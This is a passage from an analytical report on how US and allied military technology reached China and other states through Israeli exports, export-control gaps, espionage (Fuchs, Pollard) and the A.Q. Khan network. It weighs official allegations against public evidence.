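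Others thought Israel had given up the final say. Keinon reported a belief that the understanding would "effectively grant the US a veto" over sales to selected countries when Washington saw a threat to its security. Evron goes further and writes that the United States required a memorandum making its approval necessary for any defense or dual-use export to China. He cites Israeli press reports from 2005 and is describing American demands, which may have exceeded what Israel signed. He adds that in later years Washington reportedly had to approve certain exports to China and sometimes took so long that the deals collapsed.

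The two descriptions can be reconciled. Under an agreement to consult, Israel formally keeps the decision, but it had just seen the consequences of going against Washington's wishes. The understanding therefore probably worked as an American veto on military exports to China, whatever its wording. The Times of Israel's *10 Israelis set to be indicted for illegally exporting missiles to China* states flatly that Israel has not since exported security products to China without American approval. Much less is known about how the understanding affected sales to other countries.

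Israel had wanted to limit the agreement to China, while the United States preferred a broader one. Israeli officials again suspected a commercial motive, because Washington was considering selling India a version of its Patriot missile defense system while preventing Israel from selling India the Arrow, which Israel and the United States had developed together. American officials answered that the Arrow, unlike the Patriot, exceeded the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. That legal distinction is real, but it would not have reduced an Israeli company's loss from a blocked sale.

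The sanctions continued after the signing. The Pentagon planned to restore cooperation over several months as Israel carried out its side of the agreement. That autumn it was still waiting for Israel to take several steps, including passing a new law on sensitive exports, and a spokesman said the timetable "lies with the Israeli government".

### A new export-control system

In 2006, licensing moved from SIBAT, the defense ministry's export-promotion unit, to a new body in the same ministry, now called the Defense Export Control Agency (DECA). Until then, the ministry had controlled licensing through its own orders, and other ministries did not always know what it had approved. The Defense Export Control Law followed in 2007.

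The law required licenses for more kinds of activity and allowed officials to consider international arms-control norms as well as Israel's security. It also gave the Foreign Ministry and the trade ministry an official role in licensing. If the Foreign Ministry objects to an export, the ministries discuss the dispute or it goes to a higher level. This process would have been useful in 2003, because a diplomat could have asked how Washington would react to the Harpy work.

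Israel also adopted the control lists of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Israel belongs to neither, but it requires authorization for every item on their lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Israel Export Control Information*. DECA handles weapons, missile technology and some dual-use goods for military customers, while a civilian ministry generally licenses dual-use goods for civilian customers.

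Critics in Israel complained that the defense ministry had become stricter than Washington. Evron's main example is the ministry's ban on exports of security equipment to China, which kept Israeli companies out of the 2008 Beijing Olympics while Western companies won business there. But Shichor reported in 2005 that the United States had itself blocked Israeli defense companies from taking part directly in the Olympic security tenders, which weakens the example. Israeli technology executives also told reporters that they avoided Chinese partners for fear of losing American customers, even when the law allowed them to work together.

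The reform did not stop all technology from reaching China, nor did Israel intend it to. Trade between the two countries grew from about $860 million in 2000 to more than $8 billion in 2012, and Evron found that some Israeli companies gave Chinese customers the source code of their software to win contracts. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei set up a development center in Israel through a local company, Toga Networks, and tried to recruit engineers from the Israeli offices of its American competitors Cisco and Marvell. Engineers who change jobs take their know-how with them, and a licensing office that reviews shipments is unlikely to notice. The scale was modest, however. About 70 percent of Israeli exports to China came from Intel's Israeli subsidiary and a chemicals company.

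### The later record

In December 2013 Meir Shalit, the head of Israel's defense export control agency, DECA, resigned over equipment that had reached China through France. Israel had licensed the sale of miniature cooling devices, made by the Israeli manufacturer Ricor, to a French company. The devices went into a French electro-optical system that American intelligence agents traced to China, according to Aero Defence News' *Israel Replaces Export Control Chief* (2014). An Israeli defense official called the incident an "unintentional, procedural lapse" and presented the resignation as an attempt to avoid another crisis with Washington. SpaceDaily reports that Israel and the United States had investigated the case together.

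The official explained the transfer rather than denying it, which is good evidence that the devices arrived. It is unclear whether they contained American technology. Israel's controls had evidently improved in one respect, since the device had a license and the chief of its agency took responsibility when things went wrong. But a license for a French buyer is of limited use if the buyer can build the item into something else and sell that on. It was American intelligence that traced the system, which suggests that Israel's own checks on the final destination were weak.

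On February 11, 2021, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, disclosed a more serious case in *Joint ISA-Israel Police Investigation* (2021). It had investigated more than 20 Israelis, including former defense industry employees, on suspicion of secretly developing, testing and selling armed cruise missiles for an unnamed Asian country. People linked to that country had allegedly given them instructions and paid them well.

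In December 2021 prosecutors told ten people and three companies that they would face charges, subject to a hearing. By then the Israeli press was naming the country as China. The prosecutors alleged that the suspects had made dozens of missiles, tested them in Israel, endangering lives, and covertly exported them for millions of dollars. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Chinese buyers were competing to supply the Chinese military, which did not use the weapons. It also said, prematurely, that the suspects had been indicted. There appears to be no public report of a verdict or of what followed the hearing, so the case remains an official allegation.

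Several of the suspects came from drone companies, and a small cruise missile is not very different from a one-way attack drone such as the Harpy. The alleged broker was also investigated in 2006 for trying to sell drones to China without a permit, and The Times of Israel learned that the new missiles used a more advanced version of the same technology. If the allegations are true, the 2007 law gave prosecutors grounds to charge him but did not deter him. A licensing agency sees only the exports that companies declare, so police and counterintelligence have to find the workshops that declare nothing. In this case, they seem to have caught up with the suspects only after the missiles had left.

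Israel still prosecutes export offenses. In June 2026, prosecutors indicted Ability Computer and Software Industries and two of its officials under a plea agreement over alleged violations involving about 35 million shekels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli tech firm indicted over defense export violations*. A court order keeps most of the case secret, and the published details do not name the destination, so the case cannot be counted as a transfer to China.

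The Israel Ministry of Defense has also proposed changes to the system. Its *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* lists stronger enforcement among a committee's recommendations, but the main aim, as the title indicates, is to increase exports. The 2006 reform took licensing away from the officials who promote arms sales but left both groups in the same ministry.

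## American designs and components in Israeli products sold to China

The Phalcon and the original Harpy were Israeli systems with no known American parts. But American officials have also accused Israel of selling China weapons and aircraft technology that Israeli engineers had developed from American designs. Such sales could be unauthorized retransfers under the arms statute. The main allegations concern the Python-3 air-to-air missile, the Patriot missile defense system, and the Lavi, a fighter that Israel developed partly with American money and cancelled in 1987. Israel denied breaking its promises in any of these cases, and much of the American evidence is still classified.

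### How know-how moves without a shipment

Suppose the United States licenses an Israeli company to build an American missile. The license comes with drawings, test results and manufacturing instructions, from which the company's engineers learn how the guidance system works and which approaches have already failed. A few years later they design their own missile, using some of what they learned and replacing the American parts with Israeli ones. The company then sells the new missile to a third country, or sells the right to produce it and sends engineers to help set up the factory. Nobody has exported an American item, but the buyer has acquired some American know-how. A jointly funded project can have the same result, and working out who contributed what is even harder because engineers from both countries worked on the design from the start.

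Israel had many opportunities to learn in this way. By 1979 the United States had released more than 100 packages of technical data to Israel, about a quarter of them on state-of-the-art technology, according to Clarke's *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers* (1995). The main agreement on exchanging such data had 28 annexes by 1987, on subjects from tanks to electronic warfare. GAO found in 1983 that almost every Israeli arms project included something American.

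Clarke, a professor of international relations who relied heavily on interviews with unnamed American officials, writes that Israeli companies also reverse-engineered American weapons by taking them apart, altered the designs and sold the results as their own. Israeli officials sometimes replied that an export contained no American technology. More often they conceded that it contained some, but argued that Israeli engineers had changed and improved it so much that the product was now Israeli. Most American officials thought that any American part or technology, however small its share, brought the product under American control. This standard is much easier to apply to a component from an American factory than to something an engineer remembers from an earlier project.

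### The Inspector General's report of 1992

The US government first made the accusation in a public report on April 1, 1992. Sherman Funk, the State Department's inspector general, had been auditing the department's arms-licensing office because defense companies complained that it was slow. During the audit, officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was separate from the department, showed his staff a thick file of their objections to export licenses for Israel. The licensing office had ignored these objections. The officials suggested that Funk look into 12 allegations of unauthorized re-export.

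Funk concluded that "a major recipient" of American arms had engaged in a "systematic and growing pattern of unauthorized transfers" since about 1983, according to JTA's *State Dept. Clears Israel on Patriots*. The classified version of his report named Israel. He criticized the State Department for not telling Congress, and recommended that it approve future licenses for Israel only if the department could carry out thorough end-use checks.

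The audit is better evidence of the department's failures than of the transfers. According to *Off Target* (Emerson, 1992), an article critical of the press coverage, Funk told reporters that his auditors had never tracked an actual transfer of American technology by Israel and had established only that the intelligence reports about such transfers were credible. The bureau that Funk had criticized disputed even that finding. In a memo attached to the classified annex, it complained of his assumption that "if a story appears in an intelligence publication, it must be true". IRmep, an advocacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the annex in 2011, quotes the memo on its web page *Report of Audit*. The bureau was defending its own record, but it was right that an informant's story needs checking.

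Officials disagreed sharply about the quality of the intelligence. Clarke writes that virtually everyone in the government who followed the subject considered it reliable, and that CIA director William Webster had confirmed this in a 1990 letter. But *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an April 1992 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, cites an interagency review that found "almost all" of the reports not credible. A senior Defense Department official who had read the underlying intelligence told Emerson that Funk had misrepresented it. The documents are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

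The two sides may also have had different violations in mind. A congressional source told JTA that any unauthorized sales seemed to consist of small hardware such as screws and bolts. Menachem Maron, a former director general of Israel's defense ministry, admitted that some Israeli products had contained ordinary American components, but said Israel replaced them with its own when Washington refused export licenses for them. An unlicensed American screw in an exported missile might break the rules, but China would learn nothing from it. China could learn a good deal from an Israeli-made copy of an American guidance component, even though no American part had left Israel.

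The lack of physical proof is weak evidence either way, because the United States had hardly looked for any. Clarke reports that the licensing office had carried out only three or four end-use checks in Israel, despite thousands of commercial sales there, and none on a major weapon system. IRmep, citing the annex, reports that American officials also needed the Israeli government's permission to check shipments to private companies. Clarke mentions a secret Israeli study that confirmed Funk's main findings, but his source for it is a single unnamed American official. Funk's general finding is therefore an official allegation, based on intelligence that the government never published.

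### The Patriot allegation

On March 12, less than three weeks before Funk's report came out, The Washington Times reported that the Bush administration was investigating intelligence that Israel had given China a Patriot missile or its technology. This charge was much more specific than Funk's, but many people confused the two. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Funk's audit was understood to cover the Patriot, which it did not.

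During the 1991 Gulf War, Israel received two Patriot batteries from the United States on the condition that it not share the technology, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, March 11, 1992* (1992). The Patriot had been used against Iraqi Scud missiles. China made its own ballistic missiles, the M-9 and M-11, and details of how the Patriot worked could have helped it modify them to avoid interception. Clarke cites reports that Israel received information about the Chinese missiles in return. This information would have been useful to Israel because its enemies might have bought the missiles.

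Israel denied the charge completely. Benjamin Netanyahu, then deputy foreign minister, called the reports "an obvious campaign" to damage Israel's relations with the United States, according to Reuters' *Israel Hits Out at Allegations That It Illegally Re-Sold U.S. Weapons Technology*. Israel also insisted that the Americans inspect the missiles, according to Emerson. A 17-member team went to Israel in late March to check them for tampering. On April 2, the State Department announced that the team had found no evidence that Israel had transferred a Patriot or its technology, and gave Israel "a clean bill of health."

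Such an inspection could show that no missile was missing and that nobody appeared to have taken one apart. But according to Clarke, many American officials believed that Israel had passed on technical documents. Examining the missiles would not have revealed whether anyone had copied a manual. The Pentagon did not join the State Department in clearing Israel. On April 8, The Washington Times reported another leak, according to which two Chinese diplomats had told Americans that the technology came from Israel. The Christian Science Monitor suspected that someone had leaked this to undermine the State Department's announcement.

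In January 1993 the departing CIA director, Robert Gates, said that China had obtained Patriot technology. According to Clarke, Gates added that American officials disagreed about whether Israel was the source. Kumaraswamy describes the same "difference of view" as one between Israel and the United States. Clarke also reports, citing unnamed officials, that Defense Secretary Richard Cheney concluded after an intelligence briefing that Israel was responsible.

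Even if Gates was right that China had the technology, Israel was not the only possible source. Several other countries had Patriots, and a spy could have taken documents from the United States. The only investigation with a published result cleared Israel, and nobody has since produced public evidence against it. The claim remains unproven, though the inspection was too narrow to disprove it.

### The Python-3 and its Chinese version

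Israel almost certainly sold China the Python-3, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile. China produced its own version, the PL-8, which the J-10 fighter can carry, and apparently sold some to Iraq, according to Clarke. The dispute is over how much of the missile was American.

American intelligence reports described the Python-3 as an adaptation of the AIM-9L, a version of the American Sidewinder missile, with a "high degree" of American technology. Israeli officials answered that the two missiles differed in size, weight and warhead, and that both came from years of American-Israeli collaboration. Ze'ev Schiff, the defense correspondent of Haaretz, told Emerson that Israel first sold Pythons to China before it received the AIM-9L. If his dates are correct, Israel could not have copied the Python from an AIM-9L in its possession. It could still have used earlier Sidewinders. Clarke writes that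 the Python's predecessor, the Shafrir-2, drew heavily on them.

Israel also said it made two versions of the Python, one with American components for its own air force and another for export with substitutes from Israel or Europe. The State Department asked who had made the substitutes. Israel refused to say, because the United States had earlier tried to stop it from buying parts elsewhere. The department then turned down license applications for Python components, and from 1992 it withheld licenses until the two governments could settle the matter. The department's denials show that American officials did not believe Israel's explanation, but they could not check it because they had no access to the export missile.

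A second production line would also have addressed only part of the charge. Emerson describes the substitute parts as "clones". If a European company copied an American part, a missile containing the copy would have no American components but might still contain an American design. It is proven that Israel sold the Python, an Israeli weapon, to China, but the claim that the missile carried American technology is an official allegation. That allegation is probably more plausible here than in any of the other missile cases, because Israel and the United States had worked together so closely on such missiles.

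### Woolsey and the Cox Report

In October 1993 a Senate committee published written answers from the CIA about China's arms trade with Israel. According to JTA's *Israel Selling Weapons to Chinese, U.S. Alleges*, China had been acquiring Israeli defense technology for more than a decade at a cost that "may be several billion dollars". Evron's estimate is lower, at $1 billion to $2 billion. The CIA believed China wanted technology from Israel that American and other Western companies would not sell it. The Israeli embassy replied that Israel kept all its commitments to the United States about China.

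The passages JTA quotes from these answers do not mention American technology in Israeli products, though later writers have often cited the answers as evidence of retransfer. The passages would be just as true if Israel had sold China only its own designs. Israel could therefore accept much of the CIA's account of the trade and still deny breaking any promise.

The first chapter of the 1999 Cox Report, *PRC Acquisition of U.S. Technology*, went further. In it, the House Select Committee stated as fact that Israel had made "significant transfers" of American military technology to China in the mid-1990s. These included avionics (an aircraft's electronic systems) and missile guidance "useful for" China's new F-10 fighter, now known as the J-10. On cruise, air-to-air and ground-to-air missile technology, the committee wrote only that Congress and several agencies had investigated allegations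 of transfers. Some newspapers missed this distinction. Globes' *Congressional Report on Chinese Spying Indicates Israeli Involvement* reported that the committee had said there was evidence about cruise and ground-to-air missiles.

The public version of the committee's report contains no details of the transfers, as J. Weekly pointed out at the time. The committee had put details of foreign governments' sales in its classified report, and the Clinton administration would not release them. The public endnotes for the passage list two press articles and a book on China's arms purchases. One of the articles, from 1996, is titled "Congress Calls for Sanctions if Israeli Technology Transfer to China is Proven", so it evidently treated the transfer as unproven. The committee may have had much better classified evidence, since it deleted all classified references from the notes.

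Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) criticized other parts of the Cox Report, on Chinese policy, nuclear weapons, and missile and space technology, for factual errors and weak inferences. Their objections are a reason not to accept the committee's conclusions without seeing the evidence, though they do not refute the passage on Israel.

### The Lavi and the J-10

The Lavi first flew on December 31, 1986, and Israel cancelled it eight months later. In 1988 The Sunday Times reported that Israel and China had agreed to develop a fighter derived from it, but Israel's defense minister denied this. China's J-10 first flew in March 1998. The two aircraft look alike, and many writers have concluded that the J-10 descends from the Lavi.

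The Lavi and the J-10 are both single-engine fighters with a triangular main wing and canards, which are small wings in front of the main one. But several European fighters of the same period, including the Gripen, also used this layout. Chinese designers attribute the J-10's canards to the J-9, a fighter the same Chengdu design institute had worked on in the 1960s and 1970s. Our China Story's *The Father of China's J-10 fighter jet* credits the proposal to the J-10's chief designer, Song Wencong, who had also worked on the J-9. The institute's design won an official competition in February 1984, almost three years before the Lavi flew.

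This is good evidence that China did not take the basic layout from the cancelled Israeli project, but it does not rule out Israeli help with the rest of the aircraft. Chinese engineers finished the detailed design only in 1994, and by then Israel had a team of experienced fighter engineers with no fighter to build. An aircraft of this type is usually unstable in flight, so computers must constantly adjust its control surfaces. Help with the software for those computers could have saved China years without making the J-10 look more like the Lavi.

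Most of the testimony is indirect. In 2006 engineers at a Russian institute that had advised on the J-10 described it as "more or less a version" of the Lavi, but also as a "melting pot" of technology from different countries. Two years later Jane's, a defense publisher, reported that China had benefited from technical information about the Lavi, citing senior Russian engineers who had heard this from Chinese colleagues. Aerospaceweb's *Chengdu J-10* mentions a claim by Russian engineers that a Lavi prototype was in the Chengdu factory. This would be strong evidence if documented, since Israel built only three prototypes. The National Interest's *Did Israel 'Transfer' Military Technology to Help China Build the J-10 Fighter?* includes a photograph of Song standing next to a Lavi, which makes cooperation more likely but doesn't show what he learned.

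A press report from the 1990s, *Israel co-operates with China on secret fighter*, gave more precise details, some of which turned out to be wrong. It cited Chinese sources as saying that Israel Aircraft Industries had signed a development contract in 1992 and would build the prototype, that the prototype would fly in early 1996, and that the production aircraft would have a Chinese engine. The first J-10 was not assembled until 1997, and the aircraft went into production with a Russian engine. These errors make the report less reliable, but they don't prove that there was no contract, because development programs often change.

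The J-10's engine is also a reason to doubt that the aircraft is simply a copy of the Lavi, which Israel designed around a different, American engine. Changing the engine can change an aircraft's weight, balance and air requirements, so engineers have to redesign much of the fuselage. The J-10's first radar was Chinese, as was its head-up display.

China also had other ways to learn about American fighters. Pakistan reportedly let it study an F-16, a design that had influenced the Lavi, according to the Aerospaceweb entry. A feature common to the F-16, the Lavi and the J-10 could therefore have reached China through Pakistan. The House Select Committee noted that during the Cold War the United States had helped China modernize its fighters' avionics in a program called Peace Pearl. The committee's phrase "useful for" is also weaker than a claim that China installed American avionics in the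 J-10.

Around the beginning of 1995, the State Department investigated whether Israel had passed on American technology from the Lavi. JTA's *U.S. Launches an Investigation into Alleged Israeli Sales to China* reports that officials confirmed the investigation. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin assured the American defense secretary, William Perry, that there had been no such transaction. There appears to be no public record of the result. A clear violation could have led to sanctions against Israel, but the investigators may have found nothing, or the two governments may have settled the matter privately.

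Israel probably helped China with the J-10. The House committee and the Russian engineers agree that it did, and the Arms Control Association includes the fighter in its account of Israeli-Chinese military cooperation. It is much less certain that the help included American technology. American money paid for much of the Lavi's development, but Israeli engineers also produced their own designs for it, and Israel could have sold those to China without passing on anything American. The Cox Report contains the only official finding that American technology was involved, and the evidence for that finding is secret.

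### Why proof weakens as engineers change a design

An unmodified American component may have a part number, and an investigator can ask the manufacturer who bought it. A copy made by the holder won't have that number, but it may have the same dimensions, materials or even mistakes as the original. A shared mistake is especially good evidence, because two teams are unlikely to make the same one independently. If engineers change the size, the engine or the electronics, they have to redo the calculations and may remove these traces too. The two products may then share only a general principle, which the second team could have found in published research or worked out for itself.

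An investigator would need drawings and software from both countries to compare the designs properly. China has no reason to provide them, and Israel would not even name the suppliers of its Python parts. An official told JTA that the subject was a "gray area" because countries often improve on military technology and then sell it as their own.

It can even be unclear which country learned from the other. In 1992 two American columnists accused Israel of negotiating to sell China a cruise missile, the STAR, with American technology from a missile called the HAVE NAP. But the HAVE NAP was the American version of an Israeli missile, the Popeye. Air Force officials told Emerson that Israel had developed it, and the Air Force had bought it from Israel. The columnists then cited a Pentagon memo reporting that as much as 99 percent of the HAVE NAP's technology might be American. According to Clarke,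 the memo attributed this figure to Martin Marietta, the American company that helped produce the missile, and Israel had promoted the Popeye to the Air Force as 95 percent American. Both accounts may be partly right, since an Israeli missile can contain a great deal of American technology. With so much joint work, the percentage depends heavily on how one counts.

Physical evidence is better, though it may not show how a weapon reached a third country. In the 1980s American intelligence agencies obtained an American cluster bomb in Ethiopia. Clarke cites this as proof of an Israeli retransfer, but Defense Department officials told Emerson that the cluster bombs found there came from a Chilean company. After the 1991 Gulf War the United States recovered evidence that American thermal sights, which let a tank crew see in the dark, had reached China. China had fitted them to tanks and sold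 some of the tanks to Iraq, which used them against US Marines. Former American officials told Clarke that both Israel and a Dutch company, Delft, had sold China such sights without permission. A sight from a captured tank could therefore have come through either, unless the manufacturer's records showed which one had received it.

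## Secrets passed on by spies and insiders

A holder can also lose technology to spies and dishonest insiders, without its government's consent. This is harder for a supplier to prevent than an arms sale. Washington could make Israel cancel the Phalcon contract because it knew about the contract and the Israeli government had the power to end it. Such pressure cannot stop a spy whom the holder's government has not detected.

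Sharing a secret with an ally increases the number of people who can betray it. The supplier vets its own staff but usually has to trust the holder to vet everyone on the other side. A rival can then target whichever country vets its people less carefully. The rival may already have a spy among the holder's staff, and the agreement then gives that spy access to the supplier's secrets. This happened when British scientists joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War.

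### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled from the Nazis to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined the British atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys, and began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 provided for atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States, and Fuchs went to America with the British mission.

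British vetting of Fuchs was thin. In 1941 MI5, the domestic security service, asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had attracted attention for his politics. The chief constable replied that Fuchs had not, and that Fuchs's professor, Rudolf Peierls, vouched for him. The British had earlier received an accurate accusation that Fuchs was a Communist, but it came from the Gestapo, so they reasonably distrusted the source and did not take it seriously.

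British officials then assured General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb program, that British security had cleared every member of the mission. The Americans accepted this "without further inquiry", according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Groves therefore relied on MI5, which had relied on a police chief and a professor's good opinion. A second investigation might not have helped much, since the Americans would have had to ask the same people in Birmingham and read the same files.

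Fuchs had very wide access once he joined the program. In New York in 1944 he worked on one method of enriching uranium, and he was one of three British scientists who could see every part of that work. In August he moved to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where he stayed until June 1946. He gave papers and spoken information to an American courier, Harry Gold, who delivered them to Soviet officials. American secrets thus went from the United States to Moscow without passing through Britain. After Fuchs returned to England, he ran the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory, and gave the Soviets information about its work too.

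The British trusted the Americans in turn. When Fuchs returned to Britain after two years at Los Alamos, they had little reason to think the Americans had missed something. MI5 reviewed him again after he joined Harwell but let him stay. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to clear him for another visit, and the commission did so about two weeks later. By then a British court had convicted Allan Nunn May, another scientist from the joint project, of giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

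American codebreakers eventually found the leak by decrypting Soviet messages under the Venona program. Their lead took MI5 to Fuchs, who confessed, and in March 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. As with the Israeli cooling devices that reached China through France, the supplier's intelligence, rather than the holder's own checks, uncovered the transfer.

### How much the British connection mattered

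The Joint Committee's staff estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet atomic program by at least 18 months. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and found one process far better than the others. Fuchs knew about that process, so Soviet engineers could avoid some expensive mistakes. The estimate is plausible but rough, because the staff could not know how Soviet scientists had used the information or how quickly they would have solved the same problems alone.

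Three of the four people had entered the atomic project through Britain or its joint team with Canada. They were Fuchs; Nunn May, who worked in Montreal and visited an atomic laboratory in Chicago three times; and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who disappeared behind the Iron Curtain with his family in 1950. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not know whether Pontecorvo had spied before he left, but it assumed that the Soviet Union could now use everything he remembered and his ability as a scientist.

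The fourth, David Greenglass, was an American soldier who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos. Decades later the public learned of another American spy there, the physicist Theodore Hall, whom the committee's staff had not counted. American vetting had therefore failed too, and the Soviet Union would have obtained some of the secrets even if Britain had never joined. The committee, which could count only spies who had been caught, believed that nobody had successfully spied on the American program since mid-1946, while the British program had suffered further breaches.

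Excluding the British would also have meant losing their contributions. Nineteen British scientists eventually worked at Los Alamos, according to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Peierls took charge of an important part of the research, and another member of the British mission suggested a key idea for the bomb's design. Britain was thus a partner as well as a holder of American secrets, and some of the information Fuchs gave away was originally British.

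### What changed in Anglo-American sharing

The United States had stopped most atomic sharing before anyone exposed Fuchs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) severely restricted the release of atomic information to other countries, including Britain. Nunn May's arrest while Congress was considering the bill strengthened the case for secrecy, but many American politicians also wanted the United States to keep the bomb to itself.

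By early 1950 the American, British and Canadian governments were again discussing closer cooperation, but they suspended the talks when Britain arrested Fuchs. *What's the Context?* (2020), a blog post by the British government's own historians, presents the effect as limited, because the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation and Americans knew that they had spies in their own ranks. Dean Acheson, then the US secretary of state, remembered more damage, writing in his memoirs that the talks did not recover while he was in office. The two accounts are compatible, since Britain had little access left to lose but missed a chance to gain more.

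Britain also tightened its vetting in the early 1950s by introducing "positive vetting", in which investigators looked into the background of people in sensitive posts instead of just checking whether the files contained anything against them. The file check had failed with Fuchs. American doubts about British security persisted, or at least British politicians thought they did. In Hansard (1955), the record of parliamentary debates, a member asked whether such doubts still prevented a full exchange of information. The minister answered that, as far as he knew, the Americans were "quite satisfied", and denied that FBI agents were working in British atomic establishments.

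Full cooperation on nuclear weapons resumed only in 1958. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, so the United States had more to gain from British help and less to protect. Better vetting may have made the 1958 agreement easier to defend in Congress, but it was probably not the main reason for it.

### Did Pollard's documents reach Moscow?

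Jonathan Pollard, an intelligence analyst for the US Navy, gave Israel a large number of secret American documents in 1984 and 1985. He pleaded guilty, so this part of the case is proven. Some people also claim that some of the documents then reached the Soviet Union. If so, stolen American technology and intelligence would have passed through Israel to a US rival.

The American journalist Seymour Hersh is the best-known source of the claim. In his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, he wrote that the Israeli leader Yitzhak Shamir had arranged for some of Pollard's material to go to Moscow. His main named source was Ari Ben-Menashe, a former employee of Israeli military intelligence, whom congressional investigators later found unreliable on another subject. In a 1999 article for The New Yorker, Hersh reported that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had told a colleague that Israel traded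 Pollard's information to get Soviet Jews permission to emigrate. Casey had died in 1987, so nobody could ask him to confirm the remark or give his evidence for it.

Others have suggested that Soviet agents in Israel obtained Pollard's documents, which could have happened without any decision by Israeli leaders. The Soviet Union did have agents there. One of them, Marcus Klingberg, was a senior scientist at a secret Israeli biological research institute, but Israel arrested him in 1983, before Pollard began spying, so he could not have passed on the documents. His case makes it a realistic possibility that another Soviet agent had access to Israeli secrets, but it is not evidence that one obtained Pollard's documents.

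The CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), which the government declassified with deletions in 2012, examines the damage Pollard caused. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington that obtained the document, Pollard's Israeli handlers mainly asked for information on Arab states, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, and not on the United States. They asked about subjects such as Syrian drones, Egyptian missiles and Soviet air defenses. One handler said the main aim was to get the best American intelligence on Israel's Arab enemies and the Soviet military support they received.

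Israel had its own obvious uses for the information, so it is unlikely to have run Pollard to supply Moscow, though it could still have traded some of the papers afterward. American reports on Soviet air defenses would have been valuable to the Soviet Union because they showed how much Washington knew. But they would also have shown what Israel now knew about its enemies' weapons, so Israel would have harmed itself by handing them over.

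Israel has denied passing the material on. Pollard's defenders add that American officials may have blamed him for damage done by Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who betrayed many of the agency's Soviet informants from 1985 and whom the FBI did not arrest until 1994. This removes one reason to suspect that Pollard's papers reached Moscow, though it doesn't show that none did. The emigration figures don't support the theory of a trade either. The Soviet Union let out only about a thousand Jews a year in 1985 and 1986, compared with more than 50,000 in 1979, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms are enough to explain the later rise.

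The claim is unproven. It depends on second-hand accounts and unnamed officials, and no public evidence identifies a document that reached Moscow or a person who took it there.

### One theft, several nuclear programs

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole European technology, not American. In the early 1970s he worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm involved in a Urenco project. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up Urenco to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines can produce fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs.

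Dutch officials grew suspicious of Khan in 1975, after he reportedly asked odd questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. In October FDO moved him away from enrichment work. On December 15 he left suddenly for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The list may have been almost as useful as the blueprints. Pakistan had already begun buying components from Urenco's suppliers that August, and it could use the list to find suppliers for the rest.

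Pakistan was an American partner for much of the time it was developing these centrifuges. In the 1980s the United States gave Pakistan large amounts of aid because it was helping the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union. Washington was strongly suspicious of the nuclear program, but it never had the rights over the centrifuges that it would have had over an American fighter jet. The European governments had no agreement with Pakistan to enforce either, since Khan had simply taken the designs.

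Khan's purchasing network originally served Pakistan's own program. It later supplied several other countries, as the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Indict Family for Nuclear Smuggling* explains. The change was fairly easy because the network already had drawings, middlemen and companies willing to manufacture parts, and Khan could sell copies of the same design to several customers. A workshop in Malaysia, which had no nuclear weapons program, made centrifuge components for Libya.

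The evidence is strongest for Libya, which gave up its weapons program in 2003 and let American and international inspectors examine what it had bought. Three Swiss engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, pleaded guilty in 2012. They admitted knowingly helping Libya's weapons effort from the late 1990s until June 2003, according to Albright and Rietz of the Institute for Science and International Security. Iran told international inspectors that it had obtained centrifuge designs through foreign middlemen. For North Korea, the main public evidence is a statement by Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that Khan had sent it centrifuges. The transfers to all three countries of centrifuge technology that originated in the Netherlands are proven or very probable.

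It is less certain that Khan acted without his government's consent. In February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television and said the government had not authorized the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him. Khan later claimed he had taken the blame for others. Some shipments were so large that it is hard to believe nobody in the military knew about them. But even if some officers helped him, that would not show the government as a whole had decided to sell.

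The network also sold Libya an almost complete set of blueprints and instructions for a fairly basic nuclear warhead of Chinese design, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?* Pakistan had reportedly received the design from China. If so, the original supplier this time was China rather than a European country, and the design leaked from its friend Pakistan.

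### Files that nobody can count

Swiss investigators collected the Tinners' files in 2004. The files included digital copies of a second warhead design, more advanced than the one in Libya and believed to be Pakistani, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. The Tinners had been working for the CIA since 2003 but apparently did not tell it about the designs, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2008) reported. The files were encrypted, and American intelligence seems to have been unable to read them until 2007. By then, any other copies could have been circulating for years.

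The Swiss government destroyed the files, saying it wanted to keep the designs from spreading. Dawn, summarizing an investigation by The New York Times, attributed the destruction to pressure from the CIA, which feared that its relationship with the Tinners would become public. Both motives could have played a part. Investigators needed the files to work out who else had received them. Copies of some of the documents later turned up in the Swiss prosecutors' archive.

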